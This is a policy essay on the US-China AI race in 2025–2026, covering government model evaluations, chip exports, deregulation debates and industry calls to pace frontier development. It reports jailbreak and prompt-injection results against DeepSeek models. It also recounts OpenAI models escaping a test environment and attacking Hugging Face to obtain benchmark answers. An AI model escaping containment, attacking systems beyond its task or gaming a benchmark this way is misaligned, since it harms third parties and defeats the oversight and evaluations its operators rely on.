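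It was less careful about DeepSeek itself, which it called "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving evidence. It even attributed the models' willingness to help with fraud and intellectual property theft to the Communist Party's view of American property rights. More likely, a small company had put little effort into safeguards. Amodei, who was at least as worried about Beijing, described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" who answered to an authoritarian government.

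### The government's evaluation

OpenAI had also suggested that the government compare American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries". In July the White House ordered such evaluations in its AI Action Plan, and on 30 September the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published one. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was previously called the US AI Safety Institute. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, a May update of R1, and V3.1) against Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. One of the OpenAI models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, so Altman had acted on his change of mind by then.

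NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best from DeepSeek, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.
- One American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average.
- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
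- Software agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. Its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI and serving as the industry's main contact in the government, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese official narratives four times as often as American models did, but it announced no matching test for American official narratives. The evaluation covered only one Chinese company, so it can't show how far behind China as a whole was.

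Still, most of the results are specific enough for others to check, and CAISI acknowledged the growing popularity of the Chinese models. The safety results are the most useful to a company choosing a model, and they don't depend on which country is ahead.

In January, Trump and Sacks had treated DeepSeek's strength as a reason for America to compete harder. Lutnick now said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and he concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" and that his department would keep America in the lead. He was mostly arguing about which models people should use, so he was not simply giving the January advice for the opposite reason. But he did not mention that if the rival really is far behind, the case for accepting risks to stay ahead is weaker.

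### V4 and the eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro, the largest version of DeepSeek's next major model, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* calls it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and puts it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which a developer can't prepare for.

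The eight-month gap reflected a large difference in ability. CAISI scored all the models on one scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September CAISI had found an American model to be cheaper than V4 Pro's predecessor. CAISI reported the reversal plainly, which makes its other findings more credible. This time the announcement had no quotation from Lutnick.

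The result does not clearly support either side of the argument over chips. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind US models, and he expected that few companies could keep up as spending grew. Critics expected scarcity to make China faster. Fifteen months later, an estimate using a different method put the gap at about eight months, so it had not clearly widened or narrowed.

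Each side can explain this without changing its position. By early 2026 the Trump administration was allowing conditional chip sales to approved Chinese customers, so supporters of controls can say that their policy was never fairly tested. The Cipher Brief, which was still asking a year after R1 whether controls had backfired, said the new sales might backfire too, by helping to fund the Chinese AI that would replace American products. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither side had said in January 2025 how large a gap, in months, would prove it wrong.

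## From reaching AGI first to selling American technology: US policy in 2025

The arguments over DeepSeek were mostly about how close China was to catching up. In 2025 the Trump administration still wanted America to win the AI race, but its officials defined winning differently than Biden's had.

### Two ways to win

A week before Biden left office, reporters asked his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to name the greatest threat to the country. He said China or Russia would be easy answers, but chose the "breathtaking speed" at which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that, in private, Biden's senior officials kept coming back to China. They said they had calculated every move to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch", and had restricted chip exports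 for that reason.

Transformer traces this strategy to three ideas that spread among officials after ChatGPT came out: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, withholding chips makes sense even at a high cost to American companies, because a rival short of chips when AGI arrives could not catch up later.

David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, measured victory by market share instead. In July 2025 he told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had "say, 80% market share" in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If the Chinese company Huawei had 80 percent, he said, America would have done something very wrong. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI under Sacks, said in September that "the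 metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

This is more definite than "dominance" because Sacks gave a number and a date, so anyone can check in 2030 whether America has won by his standard. But he was less clear about which market he meant. MeriTalk quoted him on another occasion as referring to 80 percent of "global compute". Krishnan wanted to measure chips, models and applications together, perhaps by counting the pieces of text that models process, though nobody has good figures for Chinese systems. If most of the world ran Chinese open-weight models on Nvidia's chips, America would have won if the measure were compute, but not if it were models.

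Krishnan also gave a reason to drop the older goal. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025)). OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman, who had been eager in January to say that AGI was near, now thought the term was not useful. Sacks declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Those narratives were based on the assumption that one leading model would suddenly take off toward AGI, Fortune (2025) reported, whereas Sacks saw five American companies competing hard at the frontier (his post is quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)).

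Zvi replied that GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend, and that one disappointing model was not enough evidence that AGI was far away. He thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable only if "imminent" meant within about a year. One of Zvi's readers shared Krishnan's doubts and was more convinced than ever that language models would not lead to AGI, but these doubts did not disprove the forecast.

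The timing also counts against GPT-5 as the explanation. By mid-July, Sacks had already defined winning as market share, and GPT-5 came out in August. He may have had earlier reasons to doubt that AGI would arrive suddenly. He may also have found market share a natural goal after a career as a technology executive and investor.

The two administrations' approaches partly overlapped. The AI Now Institute argues that both acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reports that people who promoted the race in 2025 still talked about reaching superintelligence as well as setting standards. But the two goals imply different policies.

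| | Reaching AGI first | Holding the largest market share |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the race | Somebody builds AGI | Nothing, though Sacks proposed a check after five years |
| Cost of coming second | Possibly permanent | Lost sales and influence, some of which America could win back |
| Chips for China | Withhold them | Sell them, unless they help Chinese models win more customers than the sales are worth |
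| Safety testing | Prevents a disaster, but a delay might lose everything | Reassures customers, and a short delay loses few of them |
| Allies | Partners in withholding chips | Customers |

The row on testing is the surprising one. In the earlier formula pL − r, changing the goal from reaching AGI first to selling American technology makes L, the loss if the rival wins, much smaller. One month is only a sixtieth of a five-year contest for customers. That should make officials less willing to accept risks for speed, yet Biden's officials, who feared the larger loss, asked companies to test their models, and Trump's did not. The Trump officials' position is consistent if they also thought that r, the added harm from accidents when going fast, had fallen, as people who think AGI is distant naturally would. But that reasoning depends on AGI being distant, and the assertion that imminent AGI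 had been "effectively proven wrong" was weak support for it.

The administration's policy toward allies was more consistent with its goal. The Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule that put countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips many of them could buy, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Sacks complained that Biden's officials had treated diffusion as a dirty word when it was "how technology companies win". Trump's tariffs, however, conflicted with the goal. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argued that his trade policy and treatment of traditional allies were putting a long-term victory over China at high risk.

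### From the January order to the December order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office and issued his own three days later to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called Biden's requirements "onerous". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the new order effectively ended the requirement to test models for safety. The order also called for the AI Action Plan that followed in July.

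On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the blog post in which James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the decision, referring to a "global competition" in which "democracies should lead". OpenAI's founders had feared in 2017 that Hassabis would reach AGI first. China had published its plan to lead the world in AI a year before Google made the pledge, so competition alone doesn't explain why a promise that was right in 2018 was wrong in 2025. The better defense is that democracies can't lead militarily if their best AI companies refuse to supply their armies. That defense supports selling AI to the Pentagon but not building it faster, since Google could have built it just as fast with the pledge in place.

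A week later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and cautioned Europeans against working with them. His warning about theft is an argument for better security. His complaint about regulation makes most sense if winning means gaining market share, since strict European rules restrict American companies that sell in Europe but do little to help China reach AGI.

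Senator Ted Cruz connected regulation to China more directly when he announced the May hearing, "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had once asked Zuckerberg about European privacy rules, agreed at the hearing that "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

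Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race. Sacks had proposed checking who had won after five years, so the moratorium would have lasted twice that long, but it never became law.

In late July, Trump gave his first major speech on AI, released the Action Plan and signed three orders, which Sacks (2025) summarized in a thread on X. One order sped up permits for data centers and power. Another promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications to friendly countries, because winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Trump said that Biden's export restrictions had driven "even our friends into the arms of China". He also wanted one federal standard to replace the laws of fifty states.

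The third order barred the government from buying what Trump called "Woke AI". Sacks explained that "it matters how we win", because winning would mean little if American models enforced an ideology as Chinese ones do. The administration thus accepted that a rule could be worth the burden it puts on companies, even during a race. The order covers only government purchases, so the burden is smaller than a general law's would be. But anyone who accepts this reasoning for political bias has to answer the same argument for safety rules on its merits.

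After Congress failed to block state AI laws, Trump signed another order in December to weaken them. The order said global dominance required companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", Fortune (2026) reports. The next month Sacks worried that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states", America could lose. That number explains why companies would dislike a patchwork of laws, but neither it nor OpenAI's count of 781 bills the previous March shows how many months the laws would delay them.

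By then companies were also spending heavily on elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the firm Andreessen Horowitz had launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer also reports on a meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai, held as the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's view, reported second-hand, but it describes an effect that American officials seldom considered.

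### Selling chips to China

In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The Commerce Department soon blocked even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's export rules. Nvidia expected the new restrictions to cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

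By the summer, Trump had reversed the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none of them. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government then arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from the chip sales to China.

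Nvidia and the White House made two main arguments for selling chips to China. The first was that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, and Lutnick wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The second argument, made by Krishnan, was that every chip Nvidia sold in China took revenue from Huawei and so slowed Huawei's progress.

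Dario Amodei told the same Axios conference that "it is mortgaging our future as a country to sell these chips to China", as quoted in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. He said chips might be America's only remaining advantage. He also argued that the sales would undermine even the goal of gaining market share, because Chinese companies could use the chips to improve their models and win customers from American companies. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the models that Chinese companies train on them.

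Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips a year and Huawei can make 400,000 that are as good as Nvidia's, but buyers prefer Nvidia's.

| Nvidia sells | Huawei sells | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 900,000 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, China has more than twice as many chips as in the first, and Huawei has lost no sales. Krishnan's argument holds only once Nvidia sells more than 600,000 chips, when the shortage ends. DeepSeek's statement that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck suggests that China still had a shortage in early 2025, as in the earlier rows, which supports Amodei's argument.

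The argument about dependence can still hold, because developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips may stay with them even after Huawei catches up. But it requires China to be willing to buy the chips. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered officials in China, where the opium trade is still remembered. Beijing told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later its internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Axios suggested instead that Beijing had accepted Krishnan's reasoning and was protecting Huawei. Under either explanation, China was willing to give up good chips to avoid depending on them, which makes a strategy of making it dependent less likely to work.

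The government's 15 percent share of sales fits neither goal. It doesn't make a sale any safer if the chip would help China reach AGI first, and if the sale would help America win customers, it taxes a company that is advancing the government's own goal. On sales of $8 billion a quarter, the government would take $1.2 billion that Nvidia could have spent on research.

By early 2026, the administration was also allowing conditional sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers. The effect depends on how many chips Nvidia ships, because a few thousand would do little to strengthen Chinese laboratories or tie them to American technology. Sullivan told The Verge that the sellers would get more orders in the short term while building up "a competitor that is going to squeeze them over time".

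The United States would still have some reasons to withhold chips from China if it abandoned the race to AGI. The security commission had wanted controls in 2021 partly because of Chinese surveillance, and the Chinese army can use advanced chips whether or not AGI is near. The Action Plan also promised to keep adversaries from using American innovations "to their own ends".

### Does winning require giving up regulation?

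Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety that oversight would provide. He argues that this claim depends on three premises, which are that speed produces a durable lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He concludes that all three are false, but his evidence is much better for some than for others.

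#### A durable lead

Abiri points out that Chinese models nearly caught up on common tests during 2024, although America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He attributes this to the openness of AI research, the movement of researchers between companies and countries, and falling costs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years. Test scores overstate some of the convergence, because they bunch together on an old test once every good model gets most of the questions right. Even so, a few months gained by dropping rules seems unlikely to turn into a lead of many years.

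A defender of deregulation can reply that short leads make speed more important. If rivals copy every advance within months, a country stays ahead only by continuing to advance, and will soon fall behind if it stops to write rules. This is right, but it means America would have to do without the rules for as long as it wanted to stay ahead, whereas Abiri's opponents, in his paraphrase, promise to "win first, tidy up later". Abiri concedes that even a year's lead might be worth the risk if it brought a decisive military advantage.

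Another reply, which suits Sacks's goal better, is that a company can lose its technical lead and still keep its customers because changing suppliers is expensive. Abiri mentions this argument, with the example of Microsoft's 400 million paid Office users, but most of his evidence is about model performance rather than whether customers switch. His argument that a lead won't last is therefore stronger against Biden's win condition than against Trump's. But the expense of switching also gives companies a reason to be careful, since a customer choosing a supplier for ten years will want one it can trust. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI-governance company Credo AI, said at the Axios conference that America would lose to China if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework.

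#### Rules that cost real time

Abiri is right that American officials often imagine China as having no rules. He counters the claim that China races unrestrained by pointing to Baidu, which had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it. But this example also shows that rules can cause long delays. He adds that once the paperwork was standardized, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks, which is better evidence that a review can be quick.

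Much of his other evidence comes from outside AI. British financial start-ups that completed testing under a regulator's supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the ones that passed were probably better companies to begin with. He presents one survey as AI-specific evidence, but it asked investors about digital assets. He also praises American drug regulators for cutting their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9. A 9.9-month review of an AI model would be a disaster by the racers' standards, because the government later judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be eight months behind the American frontier.

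A testing delay also matters more if it accumulates. If a laboratory can work on its next model while somebody tests the last one, a month of testing puts it one month behind in total. If testing also holds up the next model, the laboratory loses a month with every generation, and an eight-month lead is gone after eight generations. The smaller loss is more likely because most training and research can continue during a test, but defenders of deregulation are right to ask legislators whether a proposed rule would hold up the next model.

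They also argue, with good reason, that companies can plan far more easily for one clear set of rules than for fifty conflicting sets from the states. Abiri praises shared rules with predictable steps, so by his own reasoning a single federal standard could be better than separate state laws. But that only follows if Congress passes the standard. Blocking state laws without one would leave nothing in their place.

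Events after January 2025 also weaken the claim somewhat. Federal testing requirements had been gone for 18 months when Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat leading American models on several tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called this "concerning" and again asked for light regulation. He could argue that the remaining state laws were to blame, or that America would have done worse under Biden's order. But if removing rules had been the key to staying ahead, some sign of it would be expected by then. Still, Sacks defined winning as market share, which test scores don't measure.

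#### A net gain in security

For the third premise, Abiri follows a timetable that Amodei gave the Senate in July 2023. Misinformation and cyberattacks would come first, then help with biological weapons within two or three years, and later AI that nobody controls. Abiri argues that deregulation worsens each threat by removing safeguards, such as labels that show where a video came from, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and tests before a model's release. Deregulation does the most harm if leads are short, because adversaries soon gain any dangerous capability that America rushes to build.

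Deregulators can answer that American rules don't bind foreign spies, who will build or steal a model anyway, and that defenders need good models first. This is a fair objection to some of his remedies, such as labelling, since a Russian unit that writes propaganda with its own model will not label it. It is a poor objection to DNA screening, which works whoever designed the sequence, and to testing before release, which can show defenders what to prepare for. Trump himself argued that AI's "daunting power" made it more important for America to pioneer it "first and best", and "best" presumably includes safe, which somebody has to check.

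Abiri overstates his case about AGI. He writes that a misaligned AGI could never be recalled or contained, which is a serious possibility but not a certainty. He also writes that rules made now would have few downsides if AGI never arrives, which ignores his own example of American banking rules that cost over $50 billion a year.

The administration reconsidered the third premise in 2026. According to Platformer, officials decided that Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to break into computers that it threatened national security. They opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model to about 120 companies instead of 50, and began to discuss safety standards again.

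## Developers ask for a slower pace and the White House invokes China, 2026

Shortly before its Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The promise was part of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

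### February: when Anthropic would still pause

The new rules, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February. Anthropic said the change was a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

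Like Anthropic's 2023 case for building frontier models, this is a weak form of the rival-laboratory rationale, because it treats careless rivals as a reason not to stop but not as a reason to speed up.

Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe depends on how much ground it costs. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful AI matters, and that Anthropic and a careless rival are equally likely to be first. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 if the rival wins, 0.1 if Anthropic wins without pausing, and 0.02 if Anthropic wins after pausing to add safeguards. With no pause, the overall risk is 0.15. If Anthropic pauses and its chance of being first falls to x, the risk becomes

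0.02x + 0.2(1 − x),

which is below 0.15 as long as x stays above about 0.28. So a short pause would help, and a long one could do harm. If every powerful model adds its own risk, and not just the first, a lone pause helps however long it is, unless it makes the other companies more careless.

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

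| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Competitors have such models or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
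| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | No |
| The evidence is unclear | It will use its judgment |

Anthropic doesn't make the promise in the third row, where a pause would hurt it most. One careless company near the frontier is enough to put Anthropic in that row. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had a similar weakness, since OpenAI promised to stop competing only with a rival it considered careful. But unlike most people who invoke a rival, Anthropic described what would restore the stronger commitment. It wanted third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether each had made an adequate case for safety.

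In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the matter either. Anthropic might later need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. RAND, for instance, considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Washington had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, so the government action Anthropic had counted on was not coming soon.

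The last reason relates to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 prediction that belief in a race would give people a reason to neglect safety. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to take a precaution, partly because of what it expected its rivals to do and partly because of a political climate that talk of a race had helped create. It had not skipped a precaution.

How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. An insider's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open admission to quietly breaking them later. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still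 included the competitor commitments as an appendix.

### May: a lead as a reason not to slow down

President Trump postponed an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. Banks and other institutions were worried about how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software, and wanted the government to vet the most powerful systems. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

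Schmidt in 2017, the security commission in 2021 and OpenAI in 2025 had all argued for haste because America's lead was shrinking, and earlier advocates of speed had seldom claimed that America was already behind. Trump now argued against delay because America had a lead. A country can reasonably want to protect its lead, but how much a delay matters depends on the lead's size. A few weeks of vetting would hardly affect a lead of several years but could use up a lead of one month. Trump gave no figure, though less than three weeks earlier his own government had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek now looked weak, but his advice was similar to what he had said in January 2025, when it looked strong. He had then called its R1 model a wake-up call and told American companies to compete harder.

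His administration's next actions were less consistent than his remark. In June he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. The same month, the White House banned two leading American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). It had to use export control law because there was no AI safety law.

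Anthropic also still argued for a lead over China. In a paper that May, it urged the government to help democracies secure "a commanding lead by 2028" by tightening chip controls, stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, and speeding up AI adoption. It cited a forecast that Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic attributed the strength of Chinese models to smuggled chips, computing rented in foreign data centers, and thousands of fake accounts used to copy American models' answers.

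None of these measures requires American laboratories to build new models faster. A country can adopt existing AI quickly while developing the next generation slowly, so the May paper is easier to reconcile with what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September than it first appears. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained about how slowly governments moved, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

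### July: the staff ask for brakes

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

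Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and several senior people at Google DeepMind. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported the letter as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for a way to slow it later, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could therefore still sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

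People had long justified racing by arguing that nobody can safely slow down alone. The signatories accepted that premise and concluded from it that companies and countries needed a way to slow down together. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described something close to a prisoner's dilemma, writing that individual companies and countries had an interest in going as fast as possible even if humanity did not (The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*). The signatories also answered the best objection to the 2023 pause letter. Jason Matheny had told senators that year that a verifiable international pause was close to impossible, and the employees were asking for the means to make one possible.

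Their statement does not mention any accident, but a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, identified the AI platform Hugging Face as a possible source of the benchmark's answers, and attacked it. On 28 July Sam Altman said the episode raised long-term questions, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself. Gold reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment.

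Two weeks later, in an essay of 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg took a different position, stressing the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). This combines the two parts of American policy since 2022, faster development at home and export controls. In 2024, he had argued that America could not keep its models from China and should publish them. His two positions are compatible if he wants to slow China by withholding chips, but he has changed his mind if he wants to withhold models.

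### September: Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

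He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
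3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra months, as Shyam Sankar of Palantir had at the time, and compared studying the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and thought an extra year or two before AI became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

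The call for a slower pace follows from Anthropic's 2023 argument that much safety research requires very capable models. Once researchers have such models, the same argument is a reason to stop and study them. It is still hard to decide when to stop, because researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models, and that will be true every year until the models are too dangerous to study. Amodei answered that they could become that dangerous within 6 to 12 months. Because his forecast has a date, others can later judge whether he chose the right moment.

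Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Elon Musk expressed support, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom OpenAI's founders had feared in 2017 as a future AGI dictator. Hassabis had already proposed an international standards body for new models.

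### The conditions on China

Amodei still treated China as a rival. He wanted pacing that would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also asked for stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation. The next day he told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*).

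These conditions limit how much time America can gain. The table assumes that America leads by eight months, as the government estimated for DeepSeek that spring, and that American developers work at half their usual pace. It shows, for different speeds of Chinese development, how long the lead would last and how long the slowdown would delay American models in reaching a given level.

| China's pace, as a share of the usual American pace | Months until China draws level | Delay gained, in months |
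|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 8 |
| 80% | 27 | 13 |
| 70% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | Never | No limit |

If China continues at full speed, America can delay by at most eight months, its estimated lead, before China catches up. Amodei wanted a year or two, so he needed either an agreement with Beijing or controls that would slow China against its will, which is why his essay about safety includes demands about chips. But if Chinese laboratories stay close mainly by copying American models, as Anthropic claimed in May, they would slow down whenever the Americans did, and America could delay longer. Eight months may also overstate the lead, since the estimate came from one company's model and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had since beaten leading American models on several tests.

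mtslive, in *America First*, asked whether the United States could pace AI alone. A slowdown requires China's agreement only if China would otherwise overtake, and some of the people who call for global coordination also say that Chinese AI is far behind. They can't insist on both without saying how long a slowdown they have in mind.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei hadn't fully supported his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asked which capabilities the lead had to cover, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he saw little reason to assume the United States would still control it. This is a good objection to treating a lead as the goal. Amodei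 could answer that losing control of AI and losing to Beijing are both real dangers, and that he was trying to reduce the first without making the second much worse.

The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, attacked the essay as a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Although one editorial doesn't establish the government's negotiating position, it illustrates a weakness that the plan shares with Amodei's 2024 strategy. The chip controls that make it safe for America to slow down also make China less willing to join.

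### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

The White House rejected the idea within two days. Trump told reporters on 13 September that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and dismissed the fears as "a hoax". He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a smart president. Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

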